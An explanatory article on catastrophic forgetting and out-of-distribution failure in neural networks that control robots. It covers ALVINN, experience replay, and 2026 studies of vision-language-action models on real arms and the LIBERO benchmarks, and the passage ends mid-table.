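# Catastrophic forgetting and out-of-distribution failure in neural networks that control robots, and remedies inspired by synaptic plasticity

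## How neural networks control robots, and two ways they fail

Catastrophic forgetting and out-of-distribution failure are two ways a neural network that controls a robot can fail. Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of an old skill when the network trains on a new one. Out-of-distribution failure happens when the robot meets a situation that its training did not cover, such as a heavier load, a damaged leg or a mug in an unusual place. Some of the many remedies for these failures are inspired by synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Some of these make the network's connections harder to change, while others let them keep changing as the robot moves.

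### Policies, weights and gradient descent

A robot's policy is the function that turns its sensor readings into motor commands. In symbols, u = π_θ(x), where x is the readings, u is the command and θ is a list of numbers that training can adjust. In a neural network, most of these numbers are weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection between two units. A unit's activity depends on the sum of the activities arriving over its connections, each multiplied by that connection's weight.

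ALVINN was a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version in which a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels set the activity of 960 input units. Each input unit connected to all 5 hidden units, and each hidden unit connected to all 30 output units, for a total of 4,950 connections. The output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van steered toward the middle of the most active patch. Current robot-control networks also turn camera images into commands, but they have far more weights. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short run of commands at a time. The VLAs that Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested in *RoboAda* have three to seven billion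 parameters.

Nobody sets so many weights by hand. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent, which needs a loss, a single number for how badly the network is doing. For ALVINN the loss compared the network's steering with that of a person at the wheel. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training moves each weight a small step the other way:

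θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here L is the loss and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls this way of copying a demonstrator "behavior cloning". The main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs no demonstrator. The robot tries actions and collects a reward, and each step follows the gradient of the expected reward to increase it.

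Engineers normally freeze a network's weights when the robot goes to work. One reason is that no demonstrator supplies the right command on the job, and often there is no reward either, which leaves gradient descent without a loss to minimize. Another is the risk that further training will make the robot perform worse. Some methods continue training on the job with a substitute loss built from the robot's own predictions. Zhang and colleagues object that these updates are made without any estimate of their reliability, so the weights change even when the robot hasn't. They are promoting a rival method, but their comparison supports the concern. None of the six gradient-based methods they tested met their standard for harmlessness, which allowed the success rate on an unchanged robot to fall by at most five percentage points.

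Forgetting is another reason. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out that training a finished network on new data alone does not work, and that companies tend to retrain from scratch on all the data, whatever the cost. For robots, this leads to a cycle of collecting data, training and deploying. The cycle can be made faster. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues had a fleet of 16 two-armed robots send their experience to a central learner, which mixed it with stored older data, updated the shared policy and periodically sent new weights back. The average success rate across eight tasks reached 95%. Even then, the learning happens centrally, and each robot uses the weights it last received.

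### Outside the training distribution

A network's training distribution consists of the situations it meets in training and how often it meets each. A situation that this distribution does not cover is out-of-distribution (OOD). For example, ALVINN learned to drive in one direction along a dirt road with a ditch on its right side and hardly any visible edge. When it drove the road in the other direction, which was OOD, it swerved from side to side. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found that they detected the road itself only weakly and relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left.

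Training data covers some situations better than others. Pomerleau reported in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1992) that a typical four-minute training run for ALVINN included few or no passing cars, and that a car passing later could make the driving erratic. He added modeled examples of such rare events to the training data. After training on two miles of highway, a network then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles an hour.

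Out-of-distribution failure is worse for robots than for a program that labels photographs, because a robot's actions change what its camera sees next. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that when a policy copies a demonstrator, one early mistake can carry the robot into conditions that the demonstrations hardly cover, where it is more likely to make another. Gammelli and colleagues call this drift covariate shift and treat it as a primary obstacle to trusting such policies. ALVINN was exposed to it because a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road and so gives no examples of getting back there. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software to make 14 more, which showed the view from a badly placed van, and paired each with a corrected steering direction. DAgger, a later method, addresses the drift more directly. The robot acts under its own policy,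 an expert supplies the right action for every state the robot reaches, and the policy trains again on the old and new data together.

A camera may not reveal that anything is unusual. In one simulated test by Zhang and colleagues, a hidden load of 35 newtons pulls on an arm carrying a box of cream cheese. The frozen policy sends the same commands as usual, and the box falls short of the basket.

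Some policies face OOD conditions as soon as they run on a real robot. Training in simulation is cheap, safe and fast, so engineers train many policies there and then move them to hardware. The difference between the simulated robot and the physical one is called the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces it to many small discrepancies. Simulators treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, although real links bend, and they simplify friction and contact. On a real robot, parts wear, and the battery's voltage drops under load, which reduces the available torque. A policy may even score well in simulation because of an error in the simulator's physics.

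Aljalbout and colleagues keep this difference between two worlds apart from the performance gap, which belongs to one particular policy:

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

J is the expected total reward of policy π in each world, with later rewards counting for less. The distinction matters because a perfect simulator is impossible to build but also unnecessary, since a policy that tolerates the differences transfers well even across a large reality gap. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends finding discrepancies in the physics by replaying the same sequence of commands in simulation and on the hardware and comparing the responses. It also warns that closed-loop control, in which each command depends on the latest sensor readings, amplifies any kind of gap.

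### Catastrophic forgetting

ALVINN could also forget, because it trained while a person drove, and a long straight stretch near the end of a session gave it many nearly identical images in a row. Pomerleau warned that this would make the network lose what it had learned about curves and always steer straight ahead. To prevent this, he kept a buffer of 200 training examples and had each new example replace an old one with a similar steering direction, so that examples of curves stayed in the buffer. Mixing stored data into new training is now called experience replay.

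In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting by training a small network on sums with the number one, then on sums with the number two. Within five rounds of the new training, the network's accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%, and by fifteen rounds it got none of them right. Ratcliff found the same kind of loss in 1990, and in 1999 French reviewed a decade of attempted cures. According to van de Ven and colleagues, a milder outcome had seemed plausible before these experiments. Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones.

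This forgetting comes from the order of training, not from a lack of capacity in the network, as a standard test with handwritten digits shows. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) describes a network that learns to tell zeros from ones, then twos from threes, and so on. After the second pair, its accuracy on the first drops close to chance. The same network learns all ten digits if examples of every digit arrive mixed together, so its weights can hold all the skills at once.

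### A controller with two weights

A controller with two inputs and two weights is enough to see how this happens. Let its output be

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2

and let the loss be half the squared difference between y and a target t. Gradient descent then changes each weight by

change in w_i = α (t − y) x_i

The error t − y is the same for both weights, so their updates differ only because their inputs differ. A weight whose input is zero does not change.

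Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2. Training starts from the weights (0, 0). The two inputs are equal, so the two weights rise together until they reach (1, 1), where the output is 2. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target −1. At the weights (1, 1), the output on B is 1, which is 2 too high. Only w1 has a nonzero input, so only w1 changes, and it falls to −1. With the weights now at (−1, 1), the output on B is correct, but the output on A has dropped from 2 to −1 + 1 = 0. The controller has forgotten task A. The growing error on A did not affect the training on B, because the loss function for B contains no term for A.

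The weights (−1, 3) would have solved both tasks, giving −1 + 3 = 2 on A and −1 on B. On a plot with w1 running across and w2 running up, the weights that solve task A form the slanted line w1 + w2 = 2, and those that solve task B form the vertical line w1 = −1. The lines cross at (−1, 3). Training on B alone moves the weights from (1, 1) straight across to (−1, 1), the nearest point on B's line, which is two units below the crossing.

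Alternating between the tasks gradually approaches (−1, 3), which solves both. From (−1, 1), training on A again raises both weights equally, to (0, 2). Training on B then returns w1 to −1, giving (−1, 2). The next round gives (−1, 2.5), and the one after that (−1, 2.75). Each round halves the remaining distance to (−1, 3). Mixed training works for the digits for the same reason, as does keeping a buffer of old examples.

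Learning a new task does not always damage an old one. Training on B moves the weights along the direction of B's input, so the output on A changes in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (1, 1) and (1, 0) the dot product is 1, and the tasks interfere. If B instead had the input (1, −1), still with the target −1, the dot product would be 1 − 1 = 0, meaning the inputs are at right angles. Training would then take the weights from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), which gives the required −1 on B and still gives 2 on A. In a network with hidden units, interference depends on the patterns of activity inside the network as well as the raw inputs, and several remedies from the 1990s tried to make those patterns overlap less. However, overlap also helps a network apply what it has learned to similar cases, so reducing it can weaken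 that ability.

### Three ideas from synapses

In animals, the counterpart of a neural network's weight is the synapse, which grows stronger or weaker with activity. Neuroscientists call this synaptic plasticity and presume that it is the physical basis of learning and memory. Robotics researchers have taken three ideas from it.

Hebbian change, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, depends only on the activity of the two neurons that a synapse connects. In the usual version, a connection strengthens when both are active together. The rule needs no target or loss, neither of which a working robot has. The weights can therefore keep changing while a robot walks on a damaged leg, which makes the rule a candidate remedy for OOD failure. However, a stronger connection makes the two neurons more likely to be active together, which strengthens it again, so the weights grow without limit unless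 something restrains them.

Neuromodulation adds a signal that controls whether synapses can change and how strongly. In animals, the signal is often a chemical such as dopamine that reaches many synapses at once. In a robot, it could be a number that rises with reward or surprise. Neuromodulation, too, is mainly used against OOD failure, to start adaptation when conditions require it. But a signal that blocks change in familiar conditions would also protect old skills.

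Consolidation addresses forgetting by making a synapse harder to change once a memory depends on it. Under one hypothesis that Zenke and Laborieux discuss, synaptic tagging and capture, an experience changes a synapse and leaves a temporary tag. The change fades unless the synapse then captures certain proteins. A real synapse thus has both a strength and an internal state that governs how easily the strength can change, while an ordinary weight in a neural network has no such state.

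The ideas conflict because protecting old skills requires weights that change slowly, while adapting to surprises requires weights that change quickly. This is called the stability-plasticity dilemma, where "plasticity" means the ability to learn in general. (Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network becomes less able to learn anything new after long training on changing data.) The two-weight controller illustrates the dilemma. After task A, task B can move only w1, and w2 stays at 1. Keeping w1 at 1 leaves no error on A and an error of 2 on B, and letting it fall to −1 does the reverse. Anywhere in between, the two errors still add up to 2, so slowing w1 down only changes how the error is divided between the tasks.

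More connections do not buy a way out either, at least for simple synapses. Zenke and Laborieux go through a calculation for N synapses that have only two possible strengths, where each new memory flips any given synapse with probability q. If memories arrive at a rate r, an old one stays readable for a time of roughly

ln(q√N) / (q r)

With 10,000 synapses and q = 0.1, a memory survives about 23 later ones. Using a hundred times as many synapses only raises that to 46. A smaller q helps more, but it also makes each memory fainter initially. This trade-off eases if a synapse's past changes affect how readily it changes again. In the Cascade model, published by Fusi and colleagues in 2005, repeatedly strengthening an already strong synapse leaves its strength the same but makes it progressively harder to weaken. Some synapses then stay quick to change while others become slow, and memories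 fade far more gradually.

### Measuring forgetting

To compare remedies, researchers need a number for how much a network has forgotten. The usual one is backward transfer, the change in success on old tasks after new ones are learned. Suppose that an arm learns three tasks in a row, and that its engineers test it on every task learned so far after each round of training. The figures are invented:

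| After training on | Open drawer | Lift mug | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 90% | – | – |
| Lift mug | 60% | 85% | – |
| Press button | 40% | 75% | 80% |

Backward transfer is the average, across the old tasks, of the success rate at the end minus the rate just after that task's own training. The drawer gives 40 − 90 = −50 points and the mug 75 − 85 = −10, so backward transfer is −30 points. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive one would mean that later training had improved the old skills, which van de Ven and colleagues say has proved hard to achieve.

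Some robotics papers reverse the sign and report negative backward transfer (NBT), which makes forgetting a positive number, here 30 points. Two papers' scores are comparable only if they were averaged the same way. If the drawer's score also counted the test after the mug training, its average loss would be 40 points instead of 50, and the overall figure would be 25 instead of 30.

Average success at the end of training, 65% in the table, cannot replace backward transfer because it does not show how much a network forgot. Van de Ven and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two networks are each trained on two tasks and both average 50%. The first ends with 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one, and the second has the reverse. If the first network had reached 100% on the old task before learning the new one, its backward transfer is −100 points. The second network's backward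 transfer is zero, which indicates no forgetting, but it never learned the new task. A report of backward transfer therefore also needs the success rate on each task immediately after training on it.

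## A robot arm taught ten tasks in sequence

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), Zhu, Hong and colleagues taught a pair of real robot arms to fold towels, hang up cups and do eight other tasks, one after another. The robot lost most of its earlier skills when they trained it on each new task alone, but almost none when they mixed in some data from earlier tasks. Two studies from March 2026, two months earlier, had reported that models of the same type hardly forget, in one case even without old data. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the study without old data had its simulated robots learn by practice instead of by copying a person.

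### The arms, the tasks and the model

The robot has two six-jointed arms, each with a simple gripper, and four cameras. To record a demonstration, a person moved a leader arm and a second arm copied the motion. Zhu and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations of each one-arm task and 300 of each two-arm task, 4,000 in all.

With one arm, the robot had to stack one bowl on another, hang a cup on a rack, press a button, fold a towel and push a box into a marked area. With two arms, it had to put bread in a pot and set the pot on a towel, place two cola cans in a box, put three fruits in a basket in a fixed order, fold a T-shirt, and pack a paper bag into a box and close the lids.

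Each task has three to six checkpoints, and the score is the percentage of checkpoints reached, minus penalties for mishaps such as knocking over a can. In the cup task, the robot earns one point each for grasping the cup, bringing it within three centimeters of the peg, making a proper attempt to hang it, and leaving it hanging. A robot that always gets halfway and never finishes could therefore score 50, so these scores are higher than success rates would be.

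The policy was Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a VLA with about 2.7 billion parameters. To build a VLA, developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to imitate demonstrations from many robots. In π0.5, a vision encoder processes the camera images, a language model combines them with the instruction, and a smaller network called the action expert produces the movements.

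Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, generate actions one token at a time, as a language model generates text. The action expert in π0.5 uses flow matching instead. It starts with random numbers, called noise, and adjusts them in small steps until they form a short sequence of commands. In training, the network receives a blend of noise and a demonstrated sequence of commands, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration.

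### Training on one task at a time

Training an existing model further on new data is called fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for 4,000 steps on the first task, continued from the resulting weights on the second, and so on. They ran the five one-arm tasks and the five two-arm tasks as separate sequences. For comparison, they also trained a separate model for each task, and one model on all five tasks at once. The final scores for the one-arm tasks were:

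| Training | Stack bowls | Hang cup | Press button | Fold towel | Push box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 |
| All five at once | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 |
| In sequence, no old data | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
| In sequence, with replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |

Without old data, backward transfer was −81.0 points. The first four tasks ended with an average score of 18, so they must have averaged 99 just after their own training. Those four scores add up to 396 and none can exceed 100, so the model must have scored at least 96 on each task before forgetting it. Earlier tasks also made later ones easier to learn. Towel folding, one of the four, reached only 52 when the model trained on nothing else, compared with at least 96 in the sequence.

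The two-arm sequence produced similar results. Backward transfer was −68.6, the final average was 38.3, and the first task, cooking bread, ended at zero.

### Experience replay

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues tested is experience replay, which Pomerleau's buffer of driving images anticipated. Their version works as follows:

1. After the first task, store a random 20% of its demonstrations. For a one-arm task, that is 100 of the 500.
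2. At each training step on a later task, draw the whole batch of examples from the store with a probability of 20%, and from the new task otherwise.
3. Extend the training from 4,000 steps to 5,000, so that the new task still gets about 4,000.
4. After each task, add some of its demonstrations to the store and discard old ones at random, so that every task has an equal share and the total stays the same.

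By the time the robot learns its fifth task, the store holds 25 demonstrations of each earlier task. With this procedure, the final average was 97.2 in both sequences, and backward transfer was slightly positive (+1.5 and +1.9).

Replay also beat training on all five tasks at once, which used the same total of 24,000 steps. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the tasks when a model learns them together. In the one-arm sequence, however, nearly all of the gap comes from the button task, where joint training scored 33.3. On the other four tasks, joint training averaged 94.9 and replay 96.5. The two-arm tasks support this explanation better, because joint training scored lower on every one. All the runs used a single random seed, so how much the scores would vary by chance is unknown.

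A much smaller store worked nearly as well. Backward transfer was +0.25 with 2% of the demonstrations instead of 20%, and −8.95 with 0.2%. By the paper's formula, a 2% store holds two demonstrations of each earlier task when the fifth begins and a 0.2% store holds one, so a single demonstration per task prevented most of the forgetting.

How often the model revisits the old data matters more. Backward transfer was −21.1 when 5% of the training steps used stored demonstrations, −8.75 at 10% and +1.5 at 20%. At 50% it rose to +8.68, but the model learned new tasks less well. Because no score can exceed 100, a gain that large is possible only if the old tasks averaged 91.3 or less just after their own training, compared with 99 without replay.

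### One scale for all movements

Replay also depends on how movements are scaled. A VLA outputs numbers on a standard scale, and software converts these to joint movements using the range found in the training data. Suppose a joint moves by up to 10 degrees at a time in one task and up to 40 in the next. If each task has its own scale, an output of 0.5 means 5 degrees in the first task and 20 in the second, and the network has to learn two meanings for the same number.

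Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the scale. The first gave each task its own scale, and the second used the first task's scale throughout. The third used each task's own scale in training but the first task's scale in testing. Using the first task's scale throughout worked best in both sequences, but it requires a first task with a wide enough range of movement to cover the later tasks.

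They then combined all ten tasks in one sequence that alternated between one arm and two. The replay settings that had worked before did not protect the two-arm skills. Zhu and colleagues think the network had learned to suppress one arm from the one-arm demonstrations, in which that arm stays idle. They raised the share of replay steps to 30% and drew two-arm demonstrations twice as often as one-arm ones. This worked, with an average backward transfer of −2.7 over the ten tasks, but replay can need retuning when the mix of tasks changes.

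### Small stores in simulation

Most research on forgetting in VLAs uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm with a gripper. Liu, Zhu and others published it in 2023 to study lifelong learning. Its main suites have ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the arm picks up the same black bowl from different places. In LIBERO-Object, it puts different groceries in a basket, and in LIBERO-Goal it carries out different instructions, such as turning on the stove or opening a drawer. LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long, has longer and more varied tasks. The 2023 policies were small and started from random weights. Plain sequential fine-tuning taught them new tasks well, but they commonly forgot the old ones.

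*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared such small policies with two VLAs of about three billion parameters each, π0 and GR00T N1.5. All the models learned from demonstrations with replay, and half of the training data at each step came from earlier tasks. The next table gives the NBT, in percentage points, averaged over LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal. The small policy in the table is BC-Transformer, with about 15 million parameters.

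| Stored samples per task | π0 | GR00T N1.5 | BC-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.2% of the data) | 58 | 75 | 71 |
| 100 (2%) | 12 | 18 | 46 |
| 1,000 (about 20%) | 0 | 2 | 26 |

The VLAs clearly needed less old data than the small policy. But with 2% of the data, the average losses were 12 and 18 points, which do not support the paper's claim that zero forgetting was frequent at that level. On the more varied LIBERO-10, the losses were 23 points for π0 and 53 for GR00T.

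The real arms, by contrast, kept their skills with 2% of the old data. One likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues stored whole demonstrations, while each sample in the simulated study is a single moment. Ten such moments may not include the grasp or the release. The models and the replay schedules also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

Without replay, the VLAs were not resistant to forgetting. On LIBERO-Object, NBT was 70 points for π0 and 75 for GR00T. Elastic weight consolidation, which makes important weights harder to change, shifted these only to 61 and 77.

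Model size seems to matter as well as the pretraining credited in the title. Liu and colleagues trained a version of π0 from random weights, and with 1,000 stored samples per task it did not forget either. When they shrank this version, forgetting appeared and grew as the network got smaller. The version without pretraining was less successful at the tasks, averaging 66% against 86% for the fully pretrained π0. Pretraining helped the model learn the tasks, and it reduced forgetting when few samples were stored.

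Liu and colleagues also tested how quickly a model could relearn a forgotten task. They trained π0 on the next task with only ten stored samples per task, which made it forget the old one, and then retrained it on the old task's complete data. It regained its best success rate in 6% to 11% of the steps it had originally needed. BC-Transformer took 33% of the original steps on one suite and 136% to 187% on the other three. π0 had evidently retained much of what it needed for the old task, even though the robot could no longer perform it. Quick relearning would help an engineer who has kept the old data, but that engineer could also have used the data for replay.

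### Learning from the robot's own attempts

The other March study used no old data and still found almost no forgetting. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with seven billion parameters, on five tasks in a row from each of three LIBERO suites. On LIBERO-Spatial, the average success rate rose from 56.9% before training to 81.2% after. NBT was 0.3 points on LIBERO-Spatial, 1.0 on LIBERO-Object and −2.4 on LIBERO-Long. Training on all the tasks at once did only slightly better, reaching 85.8% on LIBERO-Spatial. Success on five tasks the model never practiced also rose, from 51.5% to 57.1%.

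The robot learned by reinforcement learning, making about 10,000 attempts at each task and receiving a reward only when it succeeded. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts in groups of eight. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. This is on-policy learning, so the training data comes from the policy's own current behavior.

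If all eight attempts fail, the advantages are all zero and the robot learns nothing. Hu and colleagues therefore gave each model some demonstrations beforehand and chose tasks it could already do some of the time. Their robots were improving partial skills, whereas the real arms were learning from a person's demonstrations.

The third ingredient, besides a large pretrained model and on-policy learning, was low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction to it:

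W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is small, here 32. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the correction has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. After the model has trained on a task, engineers can add BA to W₀, so the model does not grow.

Hu and colleagues then removed each ingredient in turn, on LIBERO-Spatial:

| Training | NBT | Final success | Success on unpracticed tasks |
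|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 0.3 | 81.2% | 57.1% |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 29.9% | 1.1% |
| Small policy (12 million parameters) | 11.4 | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| No LoRA | 40.9 | 7.3% | 0.0% |

The small policy's NBT of 11.4 understates its forgetting, because NBT does not count losses from before a task's own training. The policy began with a success rate of 66.8%. Training on the earlier tasks then cut its success on the later ones by an average of 63 points before it was trained on them, so it had little success left to lose.

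### Why practice changes a policy less than imitation

Imitation raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did, even if the robot would almost never have done it. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions that the robot actually tries, so its behavior moves outward gradually from what it already does. Hu and colleagues express the size of this move as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With π₀ for the policy before training and π_θ for the policy after it, they write:

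KL(π_θ ‖ π₀) = E_s E_{a∼π_θ} [ log ( π_θ(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation s. The formula averages the logarithm over situations and over the actions that the new policy takes. It becomes large when the new policy often takes actions that the old one rarely took.

In an invented example, a robot picks up a mug by the rim 70% of the time, by the body 29% and by the handle 1%. In a new task the mug is full, and only the body and handle grips work. If practice eliminates the rim grip and keeps the other two in proportion, the robot will use the body about 97% of the time and the handle 3%. The divergence is then ln(1/0.30), or about 1.2. Learning from a demonstrator who always uses the handle would move the robot to 100% handle, and the divergence would be ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6. Either way the robot succeeds every time, but practice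 changes its behavior much less.

Hu and colleagues call this the forward KL divergence, but it is usually called the reverse KL divergence because it averages over the new policy's actions. The forward divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π_θ), averages over the old policy's actions. The distinction matters because the two can give very different answers, and Hu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forgetting correlated with the forward divergence. In the mug example, the forward divergence is infinite for both robots because neither ever uses the rim any more. It is plausible with either divergence that practice keeps a policy close to its starting point, but the formula doesn't show how closeness relates to forgetting.

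On-policy learning was also not enough by itself, since the small policy and the model without LoRA both used it and still collapsed. Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit of size to geometry. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so a change that helps with a new task will tend to have little effect on old ones, as was possible in the two-weight controller.

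To test the idea, they measured what they call Fisher energy:

E = Σ f_d g_d² / Σ g_d²

Here g_d is the gradient of the new task's loss with respect to weight d, and f_d estimates how sensitive the old tasks are to that weight, scaled so that its largest value is 1. E is close to 0 when the gradient is nonzero only for weights that the old tasks do not depend on, and 1 when it is nonzero only for the weight to which they are most sensitive. E averaged 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

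This fits the explanation, but the comparison is less reliable than it looks. Each model's sensitivities are scaled by its own largest value, and a model with billions of weights is more likely to have an extreme one, which would lower E for the large model regardless of interference. The estimate also ignores how weights act together.

It is less clear why LoRA protected old skills. The low rank of its corrections does not seem to explain it, because raising the rank from 32 to 512 made little difference. At rank 512, LoRA had an NBT of 0.6, compared with 40.9 for full fine-tuning, although the average complexity of their weight changes was similar. Hu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning spread its changes very unevenly and altered some layers drastically. By their measure of total size, its changes were also about ten times as large as LoRA's. LoRA may therefore have helped by keeping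 the changes small. Full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate would have been a useful check, but they kept the other settings the same.

### Where the studies agree

All three studies found severe forgetting when a VLA learned new tasks by imitation without old data. The losses were 81 and 69 points on the real arms, 70 and 75 for Liu and colleagues on LIBERO-Object, and 79 for Hu and colleagues on LIBERO-Spatial. In the studies that tested replay with imitation on a large VLA, keeping about 20% of the old data nearly eliminated the loss. Only one result showed almost no forgetting without old data, and it required practice, a large pretrained model and LoRA together.

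Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the March studies made VLAs look more robust than they are, because LIBERO's tasks resemble one another and VLA pretraining data often includes simulated benchmarks. A model that seems to remember a task may then be relying on what it learned in pretraining. This is a reasonable worry about both studies, and Hu and colleagues even trained their models on LIBERO demonstrations before the experiment began. But it cannot explain all the results, because Liu and colleagues also tested a π0 that had learned from images and text but never from robot data, and its NBT was only 1.6 points with 1,000 stored samples per task.

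Another objection is that, according to Zhu and colleagues, both March studies computed the scale for movements from all the tasks in the sequence before training on the first, which gave the model information about future tasks that a working robot would not have. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiments, though, keeping the first task's scale worked well on the real arms, which suggests that a robot may not need that information.

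They also conclude that real-world data causes more forgetting than simulation, but the figures for imitation without replay don't clearly support this, because the simulated losses were about as large. They tested neither reinforcement learning nor LoRA on the real arms, so it is still unknown whether the recipe from Hu and colleagues works outside simulation. Practicing each task 10,000 times would be slow on a physical robot, and the robot would have to succeed occasionally from the start.

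### A new adapter for each task

Storing old demonstrations may be impossible for a robot in a hospital or a home, where recordings raise privacy concerns. At the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE*, avoided both replay and practice by never changing the old weights. For each new task they add adapters, which are small networks attached beside selected layers of the VLA, and train only those. An adapter turns a layer's input x into a correction that is added to the layer's output:

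A(x) = W_up ReLU(W_down x)

W_down compresses the input to a few numbers, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W_up expands the result to full size. Old adapters stay frozen, so later training cannot overwrite them. Choosing which adapter to use is difficult because the robot receives no label indicating which past task the current one resembles.

CLARE solves this with autoencoders, networks trained to compress and reconstruct their input. Each task has its own autoencoder in each selected layer, trained on the activity the task produces there. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar activity better than unfamiliar activity, so while the robot works, CLARE activates the adapter whose autoencoder has the smallest reconstruction error.

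The same errors determine when a layer needs a new adapter. When a new task arrives, CLARE calculates how many standard deviations each old autoencoder's error is above its usual level. If all these values exceed a threshold, the layer gets a new adapter. Otherwise, it reuses the adapter of the most similar task. At least one layer always gets a new adapter, because Römer and colleagues found that every task needs some new parameters. In one simulated test, raising the threshold cut the total from 60 adapters to 16, and the robot learned new tasks only slightly less well.

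On three LIBERO suites, CLARE's NBT was between 0.3 and 1.9 points, while replay's was between 21 and 25. Fine-tuning with LoRA and no old data lost 72 to 91 points, which supports the finding that LoRA does not prevent forgetting when a robot learns by imitation. Replay did much worse here than in the studies with π0 and π0.5, which may be partly because the policy had only about 200 million parameters.

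Römer and colleagues also taught a real arm five tasks in sequence, with ten trials per task in each test. After the fifth task, the success rates were:

| Method | Bowl on plate | Stack bowl | Moka pot on stove | Close drawer | Lego block in drawer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 60% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| CLARE | 90% | 60% | 30% | 90% | 50% | 64% |

CLARE's NBT was −2.9 points, against 17.1 for replay and 80.0 for full fine-tuning without old data. With ten trials, a difference of one or two successes on a single task means little, but CLARE was ahead on all five. Its weakness was in learning new tasks. Just after training on the moka pot, which weighs half a kilogram and tilts when lifted, CLARE succeeded in only 20% of trials. The experiment on the real arm set the threshold to zero, so it did not really test whether tasks can share adapters. The adapters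 added less than 3 milliseconds to each decision, and memory use grew by about 2% per task.

In November 2026 TUM announced a robot that appears to build on this work, with an adapter for each new skill and a way to recognize when it is unsure. According to the press release, idw's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), the robot stops in a situation it cannot handle and waits for a person to help. The person works through the movement with the robot, and the recording becomes training data for an adapter. Römer says that concentrating on these uncertain cases reduces the training needed by up to 20%. Stopping can prevent accidents in out-of-distribution situations, but it does not make the robot better at the unfamiliar task.

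## A robot arm whose objects have been moved

Vision-language-action models that succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO's simulated tasks can fail almost every time when two objects are swapped or the instruction is for a different task. Two benchmarks from October 2025, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, showed this by changing one feature of the standard tasks at a time. The changed tasks were out-of-distribution, and the robot arm often repeated the motion that had worked before. Forgetting cannot explain the failures, because the models did not train between the tests.

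### Little variation in the standard test

In the standard test, a model attempts the same 40 tasks that its demonstrations covered, and only the objects' starting positions vary slightly. According to *ManipScope* (2026), a newer benchmark for instruction following, LIBERO-Object places objects at random within squares 5 centimeters wide, and LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal mostly use 2-centimeter squares. Across the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, the target starts in one of only two places, so a model can learn to associate an object's name with a place on the table rather than with the object.

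This also limits LIBERO as a test of forgetting. A model that keeps all its old skills as measured by LIBERO may have kept motions that work only in the original layouts.

### Moved objects and changed tasks

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, made five kinds of change. They restyled the objects, moved them, reworded the instruction, altered the task itself, or set the task in a different environment. An altered task might ask for the bowl instead of the bottle, but it used only objects and actions from the training set. Each model made 50 attempts per task, or 2,000 for each kind of change. Averaged over the four suites, the success rates were:

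| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
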